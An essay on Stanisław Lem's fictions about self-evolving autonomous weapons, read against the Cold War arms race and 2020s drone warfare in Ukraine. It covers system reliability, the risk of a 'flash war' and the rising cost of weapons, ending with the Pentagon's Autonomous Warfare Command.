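# Stanisław Lem on self-evolving autonomous weapons: "The Upside-Down Evolution" and Peace on Earth

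## Two fictions by Stanisław Lem and the arms race they answered

"The Upside-Down Evolution" and *Peace on Earth* are fictions by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about weapons that fight and, in time, design their own successors without people. The first, in *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* (Lem, 1983), reviews an imaginary book of military history in which weapons shrink into swarms of artificial insects and soldiers leave the battlefield. *Peace on Earth* (Lem, 1994), a comic novel finished in 1984 and published in English ten years later, has the great powers move their arms race to the Moon and leave it to run by itself. Both are satires that contain a good deal of serious reasoning about where military technology was heading.

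Lem (1921–2006) grew up in Lwów, then in Poland and now Lviv, Ukraine. His Jewish family survived the German occupation on false papers. After the war he studied medicine in Kraków but skipped his final examinations because a diploma might have made him an army doctor, possibly for life. Communist censors held up his first serious novel for years, and the experience pushed him towards science fiction, which they watched less closely. He became one of the most widely read authors in the genre, best known for *Solaris* (1961), and also wrote philosophy of technology, chiefly *Summa Technologiae* (1964). From 1971 on he published collections of reviews of, and introductions to, imaginary books. In 1982, with Poland under martial law, he moved to West Berlin and later to Vienna, and he returned home in 1988. Both the mock review and the novel date from those years abroad.

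### The arms race around 1983

In 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union held some 60,000 nuclear warheads between them, and neither had a reliable way to stop the other's missiles. They were restrained by mutual assured destruction, or MAD, which depended on the "second strike": a country must be able, after a surprise attack, to hit back hard enough to ruin the attacker. If both sides can do that, neither gains by going first. The arrangement is stable as long as enough weapons on each side would survive the first attack, so both countries put missiles in hardened silos and in submarines. More accurate warheads make it less stable because they threaten the silos, and so does anything that could shoot down the retaliating missiles in flight.

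Missile defence became a major American project on 23 March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Strategic Defense Initiative that followed, which critics called "Star Wars", explored sensors and beam weapons in orbit. Reagan presented it as a way out of MAD. Soviet planners could see it as a threat, because a country with a working shield might strike first and rely on the shield to stop the weakened retaliation. Even an imperfect shield could worry them for this reason. The two countries had signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, largely because of this danger.

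Diplomacy was going badly too. The US Senate never ratified the 1979 treaty that would have capped long-range missiles and bombers. New talks opened in Geneva in 1981 and 1982, but the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first new American medium-range missiles arrived in West Germany. By the end of the year, all nuclear negotiations between the two powers had stopped, and they did not resume until March 1985. Lem finished *Peace on Earth* during that gap. In the novel, the treaty that rids the Earth of weapons is called the Geneva Agreement.

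In the mock review, Lem's historians of the future describe the nuclear age as a contest of sword and shield. Engineers harden the silos, so other engineers make the missiles more accurate. Satellites watch for launches, so "killer satellites" appear with lasers to blind them. Hundreds of billions of dollars buy no lasting advantage. The historians also recall the clock on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that nuclear researchers founded after Hiroshima, on which midnight stands for the end of civilisation. They say the clock started at ten minutes to midnight, when it actually started at seven, but the mood is right for the time. In January 1984 the real *Bulletin* moved the hand to three minutes, the closest since 1960. According to the historians, nobody in the twentieth century expected the atomic age to end with neither peace nor annihilation. The great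 powers stay enemies and move on to other weapons.

It isn't clear from the dates whether Lem had Reagan's speech in mind when he wrote this. He could have written it without the speech, because anti-satellite weapons and laser defences had been a subject of military speculation for years.

### A history from the year 2105

The mock review opens with a narrator who has read several volumes of military history from the next century, by means he will not reveal. A certain Dr. R.G. lent them to him, apparently burned them afterwards, and died. The narrator believes that anyone who knows the future is in danger, like a man who has found a treasure he cannot defend. He could keep quiet, but then he would get no use out of what he knows. He could write it down and lock the manuscript in a bank vault, but somebody might follow him there, and a thief of even modest intelligence would eventually realize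 what he had stolen. He decides to publish everything as science fiction, which nobody takes seriously, and compares this to hiding a diamond in a heap of broken glass.

The narrator has already tried the method once. As proof he cites, by page and line, a passage in a real novel by Lem, *His Master's Voice*. The passage describes a doctrine of "indirect economic attrition", with the motto "The thin starve before the fat lose weight." He claims that Washington adopted much the same idea thirteen years later, that the West German press summed it up as arming the enemy to death, and that no one noticed the resemblance. By this point the narrator is plainly Lem himself. The joke also has a basis in Lem's life, in his reasons for taking up science fiction.

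The joking frame also changes how the argument works. Historians writing in 2105 can treat every forecast as something that has already happened and marvel at how blind people in the 1980s were. This is entertaining, but it also lets Lem skip the question of how likely the forecasts are. Hindsight from an invented future isn't evidence, so his arguments are only as good as their premises.

The invented work has three volumes. The first follows weapons from 1944 onwards. The second explains how the nuclear arms race led to what Lem calls unhumanization, the removal of people first from armies and then from weapons design. The third covers the effects on later world history, and the narrator does not discuss it. In his summary of the other two, large weapons grow too expensive and too easy to hit, while artificial brains grow tiny and cheap. Armies turn into clouds of "synsects", synthetic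 insects that have no human-like mind and are effective only in enormous numbers. People design them at first, but machines later take over the design. Officers lose their jobs, and some join a terrorist underground. Governments come to depend on computers for advice. Eventually nobody can tell an enemy attack from a bad harvest or a hurricane, and war and peace become the same condition.

The full title of the invented history is *Weapon Systems of the Twenty-First Century, or The Upside-Down Evolution*. The evolution is upside-down because life began with microscopic organisms and later developed larger forms, while Lem's weapons start out large, as bombers and aircraft carriers, and end up as small as a gnat or a speck of dust. The individual soldier's brain shrinks along with his body until it is about the size of an ant's, while the army as a whole becomes more complicated than any anthill.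 A biologist might object that most life has stayed small, which Lem partly concedes by taking insects and bacteria, survivors of the catastrophe that killed the dinosaurs, as the model for a weapon that can outlast a nuclear strike.

### *Peace on Earth* in outline

The novel takes its title from *Pacem in terris*, a 1963 encyclical by Pope John XXIII. Its narrator is Ijon Tichy, a space traveller and teller of tall tales whom Lem had been writing about since the 1950s. Tichy tells the story out of order for a medical reason, but it is easier to follow in chronological order.

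Decades of disarmament talks have failed, and the cost of weapons is ruining even the superpowers. Under the Geneva Agreement, countries move their arms off the Earth and each gets a sector of the Moon, where computers go on developing weapons in secret, even from the governments that own them. A UN body, the Lunar Agency, ships the arms and guards the borders. People are relieved until they start to wonder what is happening on the Moon. The Agency sends probes, and none reports back. Armoured landers with television cameras touch down exactly on target, then also go silent. Newspapers demand that somebody drop hydrogen bombs on the Moon as a precaution, but nobody can, because the missiles and warheads no longer exist.

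The Agency recruits Tichy because it wants a scout who will serve no single government, since whoever first learns the state of the lunar arsenals will gain the upper hand on Earth. Tichy realizes that the simplest way to keep the secret would be to kill the scout once he has reported, and he asks his colleagues directly whether they have thought of it. He travels with nineteen "remotes", artificial bodies with no minds of their own. He is supposed to stay in orbit and operate them one at a time while wearing a suit of electrodes. He sees through their eyes and feels what they touch, including pain when something hits them. During his training, unknown parties try to put him out of action, once with a remote that looks like Marilyn Monroe and once with a drugged letter that makes him laugh uncontrollably.

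On the Moon, Tichy's first remote meets its own mirror image. The earlier scouts had carried lasers, and Tichy concludes that they fired at their reflections and were hit by their own beams. He is unarmed, so the trap fails. Another remote meets a robot that greets it as a brother and then opens up its body. Another ends as a head and torso in the rubble of a battle that no side wins. The last and best remote is a powder of thirty billion grains, which can gather into fifty shapes or scatter into a mist. As a mist, Tichy slips through a keyhole into the Japanese arsenal and finds its great computer already smashed from within.

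After that there is a gap in his memory. He landed on the Moon in person, against orders, and a beam weapon there cut his corpus callosum, the bundle of some two hundred million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Back on Earth, the half that can speak remembers little of the mission. The other half cannot speak, but it controls his left hand and foot, and it pinches blonde women on buses and kicks a professor in the kneecap. It may know everything that happened, and several secret services would like to question it. Culture.pl, a Polish cultural website, writes that people see him as little more than a hard drive that no one can decode.

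Tichy hides in an asylum for millionaires, where he learns to talk to his other half by tapping Morse code from one hand to the other. He learns from his other half and a friendly professor that he brought back a pocketful of dust. The grains are selenocytes, mindless machines the size of viruses that arose unplanned from the wreckage of the lunar weapons, and they have been multiplying in the Earth's air and oceans. One morning they wipe out every computer program on the planet, and satellites, telephones, banks and cars all fail. The dust does not harm living things directly, but Kramer, a secret agent posing as a patient in the asylum, assumes that there have been plenty of accidents.

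Kramer expects someone to find an antidote within a year, and then the arms makers will dig out the old blueprints and begin again. Tichy answers that history never repeats itself exactly. Lem does not resolve the disagreement or reveal who arranged the cut in Tichy's brain. Kramer does sell Tichy a theory about the landing, for ten per cent of the royalties on Tichy's memoirs. He thinks a double agent in the laboratory that built the powder remote secretly added a program to lure Tichy down.

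### How the two works join

The mock review ends with the narrator saying that, at the close of the twenty-first century, the world powers had to accept a new type of agreement, which freed the Earth from one technological trap but led it into another. He promises to describe it separately if he can. *Peace on Earth* provides that description, with the Moon as the new trap.

Lem also puts the invented history into the novel. In the chapter "Briefing" Tichy finds a heavy book in his mailbox, *The Unhumanization of Weapon Systems in the Twenty-first Century or Upside-down Evolution*, by an author named Meslant, an anagram of "Stan Lem". Tichy's summary follows the mock review closely, often in nearly the same words, with small changes to the figures (the dinosaurs die seventy million years ago instead of sixty-five), and adds the conclusion missing from the review, the Geneva Agreement. The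 last few dozen pages are stuck together. When Tichy separates them with a knife, he finds a recruitment message with a telephone number and the question of whether he is ready to take on a burden.

The two fictions don't fully agree. The mock review dates the treaty to the end of the century, but Kramer describes the computer games of the 1980s and the software battles that followed as forty or fifty years old, which would put the novel nearer the middle. A more interesting difference is in how the weapons led to the treaty. As Tichy remembers it, soldiers were replaced by crewless tanks and rockets, which cost more the cleverer they became, until nobody could afford the race. In Meslant's account, machine intelligence becomes almost free, and the powers give up because swarms and invisible sabotage have made ordinary agreements worthless. Lem doesn't seem to have been bothered by the inconsistency,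 but anyone who wants to use his future as an argument has to decide which explanation is meant.

Neither work appeared first in Polish. The mock review came out in German in 1983, and in English in 1986 as one of three pieces in *One Human Minute*, all about books that do not exist. The novel was first published in Swedish, as *Fred på jorden*, in 1985. *Revision #42998* (Goldilox, 2020), a BookBrainz database entry, confirms the Swedish edition and adds that some German collections printed the opening chapter on its own as a novelette. Hubert Schumann's German translation followed in 1986, as *Frieden auf Erden* in West Germany and *Der Flop* in East Germany. The Polish edition, *Pokój na Ziemi*, came out in 1987. The English translation, by Elinor Ford with Michael Kandel, appeared in 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

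### Autonomous weapons, swarms and human control

Three modern terms, all used loosely, help in reading Lem. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A heat-seeking missile steers itself but usually doesn't qualify, because a pilot has already picked the aircraft it chases. Lem's historians describe a "Fire & Forget" missile of the 1990s that does qualify, because it looks for its own target after launch. They also describe an underwater mine that identifies passing ships and reports them. It makes judgements without human help, but in that role it is not an autonomous weapon because it attacks nothing. Tichy's remotes are the least autonomous, because they do nothing unless he moves. A drone that a pilot flies by radio belongs with them, however far away the pilot sits.

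A swarm is a group of many machines whose joint behaviour arises from local rules and mutual signals, without anyone steering them individually. Starlings flock in a similar way, with each bird responding to its neighbours. A thousand drones in a light show are not a swarm if each flies a prewritten route. A swarm doesn't have to choose its own targets, since people can pick the target and let the machines work out among themselves how to reach it.

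Human control means the ability of people to understand, direct and stop a weapon's use of force. An autonomous weapon can still be under human control. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980, can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew knows what it is for, decides when to switch it on and can switch it off. The generals in the mock review have no such control, because their armies have become so complex that a whole university could not inspect one, let alone command it. In *Peace on Earth*, the governments give up their control by treaty because they think it will make them safer.

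## Why machines replace soldiers: complexity, speed and cost

Nobody in the mock review decides to take people out of armies. Lem's historians put it down to pressures that already existed in the 1980s, and their argument rests on five premises:

1. The more parts a system has, the more often it breaks down, and a nuclear arsenal with its satellites, radars and command posts has an enormous number of parts.
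2. The faster weapons get, the smaller the error that can decide a war, and the less time anyone has to correct it.
3. Engineers invent weapons faster than factories can build them, so many are out of date on delivery.
4. Each generation of aircraft, tanks and ships costs far more than the last, while the price of machine intelligence falls almost to nothing.
5. Young people in rich countries are no longer willing to die for them.

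Lem concludes that armies will replace soldiers with machines, and then large machines with small ones. Not all of his premises support this. If complicated, fast systems fail unpredictably, that is a reason to keep people in charge of them. The first two premises mostly explain why the superpowers got so little security for their money. The main reasons for replacing soldiers are cost and the reluctance to fight. Speed is a lesser reason, because a person can't take part in an exchange that is over in a second.

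### A million parts

Lem illustrates the first premise with a number. If a system has a million elements and each malfunctions one time in a million, he writes, "a breakdown is certain". It isn't. Each part works with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, so if the parts fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Lem seems to have been thinking of the average. Such a machine averages one failure per run, but some runs have two or three, and more than a third have none.

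He also writes that the tendency to break down is proportional to the number of elements, which holds only while the risk is small. With parts this reliable, the chance of a failure is 1% for 10,000 parts, 9.5% for 100,000 and 63% for a million, and it never reaches 100%. But a military warning system has to work every day, and over five runs the million-part machine has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure, so calling failure "certain" is wrong for a single run but nearly right for a week of daily runs.

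More seriously, the example counts any failed part as a breakdown of the whole, which engineers build in spares to prevent. Lem knows this and mentions the space shuttle, which carried several computers that checked one another, but voting reduces failures more than he suggests. Suppose three computers do the same calculation and the majority answer wins. Each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The system fails if exactly two are wrong, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, with probability p³, for a total of 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.01 that is about 0.0003, so one failure in a hundred becomes one in more than three thousand. Voting helps only if p is below 0.5. At 0.5 it makes no difference, and above that the majority is wrong more often than a single computer.

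The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out a general theory of building reliable machines from unreliable parts by 1952. His *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) shows how to make such a machine as reliable as anyone likes, provided the parts aren't too faulty. Every signal runs over a bundle of lines instead of one, and the machine keeps restoring the majority value. In one example, a computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes, each erring once in 200 operations, needed about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between mistakes. Lem repeats von Neumann's title almost word for word when he turns to biology. He says organisms achieve reliability more efficiently, with self-repair, surplus organs and partly separate control centres.

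A vote among computers settles their disagreements, but it fails when they agree on the same wrong answer. Lem therefore mistakes the danger when he worries that a spaceship with fifty voting computers on a long voyage would suffer from the woes of a parliament, with contradictory views and plans. If one time in a thousand a common cause, such as a mistake in the program they all run, makes every computer wrong at once, the failure rate with three computers rises from 0.0003 to 0.0013. With five it is 0.00101, and with fifty it is still 0.001.

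This happened to the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its two identical guidance units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other because both tried to fit a number into 16 bits that was too large to fit, and the rocket broke up about forty seconds into its flight. Writing the programs separately helps less than one might hope. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 independently written versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. They ran every version on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because different programmers find the same things difficult.

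The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are to be expected sooner or later in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow thought extra safety devices may make an accident more likely, because each adds new interactions. Critics pointed to aircraft carriers, which seem to have both properties and run for years with few disasters. They also complained that the theory is hard to test, because its defenders can call any system complex after it has an accident and attribute an accident-free record to luck.

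Lem's historians add that nobody could test a system for fighting a global nuclear war, because no exercise or simulation would recreate the conditions. In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from a panel advising Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative for much the same reason. He explained that engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and trust it under the ones in between, because a slightly larger load has a slightly larger effect. In a program, one wrong character can have any effect, so tests reveal little about the cases nobody tried. Programmers normally make up for this by correcting errors after the software goes into use, but a missile attack would be over before they could start. They also wouldn't know beforehand what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like.

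Later in 1985, an advisory group for the missile-defence office argued against Parnas that the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central control and let small groups of weapons fight with little coordination. That reduces the number of ways one failure can spread, though it doesn't make a realistic test possible. Lem's own armies end up organized in roughly the same way.

### Speed and the fear of a "flash war"

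In older wars, Lem writes, a commander who made a mistake had hours and miles in which to retreat or bring up reserves. Once nanoseconds decide the outcome, he argues, it depends on chance, and he cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as a limit that no weapon can overcome. This part of the argument doesn't work. For an event lasting a nanosecond, the quantum uncertainty in energy is nearly 80,000 times smaller than the ordinary thermal energy in a circuit at room temperature, so other kinds of noise would limit engineers long before quantum uncertainty did. A long-range missile also still takes about half an hour to arrive. Lem's simpler point, that "lightning-fast systems made lightning-fast mistakes", doesn't depend on quantum physics.

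Two real cases show how much a little extra time matters. In June 1980 a faulty chip worth 46 cents made American warning displays show a large Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers had a few minutes to check the satellite and radar data directly, and the sensors had detected nothing. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of Patriot air-defence batteries had only seconds. Their computers classified two returning aircraft, one British and one American, as enemy missiles. The Patriots shot both down, killing three airmen.

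In each case only one side had made the error. In the feared "flash war", two automated forces would react to each other. For example, a patrol drone strays, and an air-defence system misidentifies it as an attack and fires. The other side's drones return fire, as programmed, and hit the launcher. The first side's computers classify this as confirmation of an attack and release the reserves. Each step follows a rule that looked sensible on paper, and a hundred steps may pass before an officer on either side understands the first. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, discussed the danger at length in *Army of None* (2018). The term comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to push the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points, most of it in minutes. Prices began to recover after a Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in one key contract for five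 seconds, but enemies at war have no shared authority that could halt both forces.

There are good objections to the comparison. Shares change hands at the speed of a signal, but drones and missiles take time to reach their targets, and they run out of fuel and ammunition. Governments can also keep the larger decisions for themselves, so a local exchange of fire needn't become a war. Machines may even leave more room for restraint. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. However, a RAND Corporation war game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) produced unintended escalation between forces with many autonomous systems, though it was a single game and human players made the moves.

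No flash war has ever happened, so both sides are arguing from analogy. The danger seems real for forces that face each other at close range with permission to shoot, and much smaller wherever a person has to approve the decision. But waiting for approval takes time, and a side that waits may lose the battle if its enemy doesn't. So Lem's second premise becomes a reason to remove people, though it began as a reason to distrust machines.

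### What a warplane costs

Lem's historians describe the late 1980s as a time of abandoned prototypes and halted production, with new aircraft and submarines obsolete before they entered service. Something similar did happen, partly for reasons Lem didn't foresee. The US Air Force planned 132 B-2 bombers but bought 21, mainly because the Soviet Union had collapsed. A closer match came in February 2024, when the US Army cancelled a new scout helicopter after spending some $2 billion on it, citing what drones were doing in Ukraine. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* reports that soldiers there change their equipment in weeks, while Western armies take years to buy theirs. Oleksandra Molloy (2026) notes in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* that small attack drones in 2023 mostly used two radio frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies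 from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, which made jammers built for the old bands much less useful. Old weapons can still last a long time if nothing forces their replacement, as with the B-52 bomber, which entered service in 1955 and is still flying.

Money matters more to Lem's argument. In the mock review, a First World War plane costs as much as a good car, a Second World War plane as much as thirty, and an aircraft of the year 2000 a billion dollars. In the novel, the price rises from one car to twenty, then to "six hundred times more" by the end of the century. An increase from one car to 600 in about 85 years means the price doubles roughly every nine years. If a new American car cost some $22,000 in 2000, the plane would have cost $13 million, which was cheap for a fighter even then. A billion-dollar aircraft would cost as much as some 45,000 cars, which shortens the doubling time to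 five and a half years. Perhaps Lem meant 600 times the price of the Second World War plane. That would be 12,000 cars, or about $260 million, in line with the "hundreds of millions" that the mock review gives for the end of the century.

Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive, had found a similar trend. In *Augustine's Laws*, a half-joking book from the early 1980s, he observed that the price of a tactical aircraft quadrupled every ten years, or doubled every five, while defence budgets grew much more slowly. He extended both trends and calculated that in 2054 the whole US defence budget would buy one aircraft, which the Air Force and the Navy would have to share. A 2008 RAND study, *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?*, estimated that prices had risen by about 7% to 12% a year over the previous 25 years, doubling every six to ten years. Some of the increase was inflation,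 and much of the rest came from buyers who wanted more capable aircraft.

Prices from 2025 and 2026 suggest that Lem was right about the direction. The table gives approximate prices as numbers of new American cars, at $50,000 each.

| Weapon | Approximate price | In cars |
|---|---|---|
| B-21 stealth bomber | $700 million | 14,000 |
| F-35A fighter | $80–100 million | 1,600–2,000 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor missile | $4 million | 80 |
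| Shahed-type long-range attack drone | $20,000–50,000 | up to 1 |
| Small first-person-view attack drone | $500 | 1/100 |

Continuing the novel's curve from 600 cars in 2000 gives a price of about 4,000 cars, or $200 million, for a fighter in 2025. The F-35A costs at most half that, and its price fell by more than half after the first production batch. But prices can rise from one generation of fighters to the next even if they fall within a generation. Estimates for the F-47, the fighter that the US Air Force wants next, run as high as $300 million, and the curve would be close to that by the time it arrives.

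Lem's mock review concludes that each superpower would be able to afford only 20 to 25 new planes over the next eighty years. But a constant $30 billion a year would buy between 200 and 300, even if each plane cost $1 billion in 2000 and the price doubled every five and a half years. Air forces also responded to the prices by buying fewer of the most expensive aircraft and keeping the old ones longer, and Lockheed Martin has still built more than 1,200 F-35s.

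The difference in cost between attack and defence is a harder problem. A Patriot interceptor costs roughly a hundred times as much as the Shahed drone it might have to destroy, so an attacker can lose every drone and still spend less than the defender. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Lem would have recognized this contest between sword and shield, although here both have become cheaper.

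In Lem's account, people leave the army when the rising curve of weapon prices crosses the falling curve of the price of intelligence. Taken literally, this means little, because a bomber and a microchip aren't substitutes for each other. It is more useful to compare a soldier with a machine that can do the same job, as the economics writer Noah Smith does in an Asia Times article revisiting a forecast he made in 2013. Machines keep getting cheaper, while soldiers get more expensive as a country grows richer, because they give up higher earnings and society puts a higher value on their lives. Smith concludes that human infantry will become obsolete "due to their sheer expense". His argument also connects Lem's fourth and fifth premises, because the cost of a soldier and the reluctance to be one both rise with wealth. It leaves open how many people the machines themselves need.

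### The test in Ukraine

By 2026 Ukraine was short of soldiers. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports the defence minister's statement in January that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and around two million men were avoiding mobilization. Some front-line units were at 30% of their intended strength. Ukraine is replacing the missing infantry with drones, ground robots, sensors and minefields. Yet it is one of the poorer countries in Europe and had been at war for four years, so the figures are better evidence of exhaustion than of Lem's link between comfort and cowardice. Finland is far richer and keeps conscription, and surveys there regularly find that most people would want to fight back against an invader.

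Drones now cause most casualties in the war in Ukraine. Their share rose from under 10% in 2022 to as much as 80% in 2025, according to a French study cited in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Molloy also gives about 80%, and says drones account for 60% to 70% of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment. Ukraine's official count for March 2026 is higher, at about 96%. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Plans to Expand Drone Forces to 165,500 by Year End* (2026) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as attributing 33,988 of just over 35,000 Russian casualties that month to drones.

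The last figure probably overstates the drones' share of casualties. A drone films its own attack, which makes the result easy to confirm, and Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed hits that they can exchange for more drones. It can also be hard to tell which weapon caused a casualty. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during his six months in a Ukrainian drone team. He writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that most of the team's missions were second strikes on targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. But even a large correction would leave drones as the main cause of casualties.

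Drones are cheap, though not always the cheapest option. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate military branch for drones, puts the cost of "eliminating" a Russian soldier at about $918 in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026), though it isn't clear what that figure includes. Jajcay's numbers give a similar cost of nearly $1,200 per hit, since a sortie cost about $500 and 43% of sorties hit the intended target. By Molloy's count, Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. At $500 each, that is $100 million a month, or about $3,000 for every Russian casualty in a month like March 2026. This is only a rough check, because the months don't match and many of those drones were used against vehicles or guns. A mortar shell costs under $100, and Jajcay couldn't remember a target that was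 out of mortar range.

His records of failures also bear on Lem's first premise. A quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off, but a team can keep spares. If each drone has a 43% chance of a hit, five should leave only a 6% chance that all miss. Like the calculation for voting computers, this assumes that failures are independent, and in Ukraine many are shared. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties, and sending five drones instead of one while a jammer was on just meant losing four more. Fibre-optic cable, which the team didn't have, gets around jamming, but it snags and roughly doubles the price. Weather can also cause shared failures. *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437 when Russian troops attacked in fog on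 13 November 2026.

Most of these drones have a human pilot, and often a navigator, so they aren't autonomous weapons. Other people repair, arm and supply them. The Australian Army Research Centre concludes that drones have increased the demand for human labour. Training takes three months on average, and each type of drone requires different skills. By one estimate in the same study, engineers account for half of a drone's success because they have to keep retuning radios and adapting each new model.

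*Second drone brigade in two months* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Brovdi's branch makes up only about 2.5% of Ukraine's armed forces and credits itself with a third of Russian losses, a claim Reuters could not verify. If true, that is a large share for its size, but the comparison leaves out the drone battalions in ordinary brigades and everyone who finds targets for them. ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) gives the branch's target as ten confirmed casualties per crew per month. With 15 to 20 days of fighting a month, a crew would have to hit someone about every second day. Killing 33,000 people a month at that rate would take 3,300 crews.

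Russia's drone troops grew from 86,000 at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by May, and Moscow was aiming for 168,000 by the end of the year, according to Brovdi in Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). Brovdi commands Ukraine's drone forces, so these are an enemy's estimates. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how one Russian army organized its attack drones along 32 kilometres of front in the summer of 2025. The plan provided for 458 people, or about 14 per kilometre, and 560 drones a day. Livingstone writes that on parts of the Ukrainian side, at most a dozen soldiers hold five to ten kilometres. These figures come from opposing armies and different sectors, but they suggest that in some places the people who work with drones may well outnumber the infantry in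 front of them.

Armies still need that infantry because a drone can kill the people in a trench but can't occupy it. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), published by RUSI, a London defence institute, describes how some of the more successful Ukrainian assault units attack. They use drones to find the defenders, mine the supply routes and keep everyone pinned down. Then they send in people with grenades, preferably in bad weather, when enemy drones see less but artillery works as well as ever. Tanks go along to draw fire, and a suitably modified tank can take ten to fifteen hits from small drones and still be repairable. Officers estimated losses of 5% to 10% in successful attacks of this kind, compared with up to 50% in failed attacks without these methods. The Russians also use people to take ground, in groups of two to five who creep forward under thermal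 sheeting.

More autonomy could reduce the number of pilots, and Smith expects the change to come from there. In 2025, one experienced commander told RUSI that his pilots would never let a drone steer itself on to a target while they still had a video picture, because it hit much less often that way, except against certain regular shapes such as antennas. He was judging one kind of guidance at one time, and software improves quickly. Holding a trench, repairing motors and carrying batteries to the front are separate problems, though ground robots already do some of the carrying. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, including evacuations of wounded soldiers, according to the defence minister's count reported by Reuters.

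People in Ukraine have moved back from the front but are still in danger. The military analyst Michael Kofman, whom Smith quotes in Asia Times, observed that casualties in Ukrainian brigades were shifting from infantry towards drone operators and supply troops, whom elite Russian units hunt. The battlefield has grown wider and many people are still on it, whereas in the mock review human beings have to abandon the battlefield or die in seconds.

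### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would speed up the adoption of drones and robots across all the armed services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports him as saying that the lesson of the war in Ukraine was to have a system built for adapting quickly, and that no single type of drone wins wars. This reasoning is closer to Lem's third premise than to his fourth. The command is to bring buying and fighting together, so that operators and engineers can change their equipment in short cycles. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component.

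The mission statement includes cost in the phrase "winning the cost exchange". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the one-page memo of 30 November that contains the phrase. The memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Before then, the Pentagon has to nominate a commander, by 7 January, and consult Congress, which must approve any new unified command. If the legislation doesn't come, the defense secretary can delegate powers that he already has, according to the memo.

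The team preparing all this is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers with cheap longbows helped to defeat armoured French knights. Hegseth meant the comparison to favour inexpensive drones over expensive older weapons, but Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. The longbow was also hard to use, and an archer needed years of practice to draw one properly. The Pentagon seems to have considered the need for skilled operators too. A four-star general or admiral will lead the command, and the earliest deadline in the memo, 4 December 2026, was for telling the services to create careers in robotics.

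## Artificial instinct instead of artificial intelligence

In Lem's account, cheap machines can do soldiers' work without thinking. In the mock review, the experts of 2040 are amazed that their predecessors struggled for so long to build artificial intelligence. Lem writes that the vast majority of tasks in 97.8% of jobs never required intelligence, but rather a command of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, all of which insects have. Engineers should have started with artificial instinct, meaning built-in sequences of goal-directed behaviour like those insects carry out without understanding them.

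Lem adds that instinct appeared almost a billion years before intelligence, which he calls "clear proof that it is easier to produce". He also argues that intelligence can be a handicap in battle, because a soldier wants to survive, while a bee will die to defend its hive.

Lem's figure of 97.8% is a joke about false precision. Even if it were exactly right, most of the people in those jobs would still be hard to replace, because a job can belong to the 97.8% and still include a few tasks that take thought. An employer pays a night watchman, for example, for the rare shift when something happens.

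### The wasp and the cricket

Lem uses a digger wasp of the family Sphecidae as his model of a worker. She finds a cricket and injects its nervous system with a poison that paralyses it but doesn't kill it. She digs a burrow in the sand, sets the cricket down beside it and goes in alone to check for damp and ants. Then she drags the cricket inside, lays an egg and flies off to start again. The larva feeds on the living cricket until it turns into a pupa. Lem sees command of the situation in how she picks and anaesthetizes her prey, skill in her digging, care in her inspection, and enterprise in completing the whole task. He thinks her nervous system might even be large enough to drive a truck long distances, if evolution had programmed it for that.

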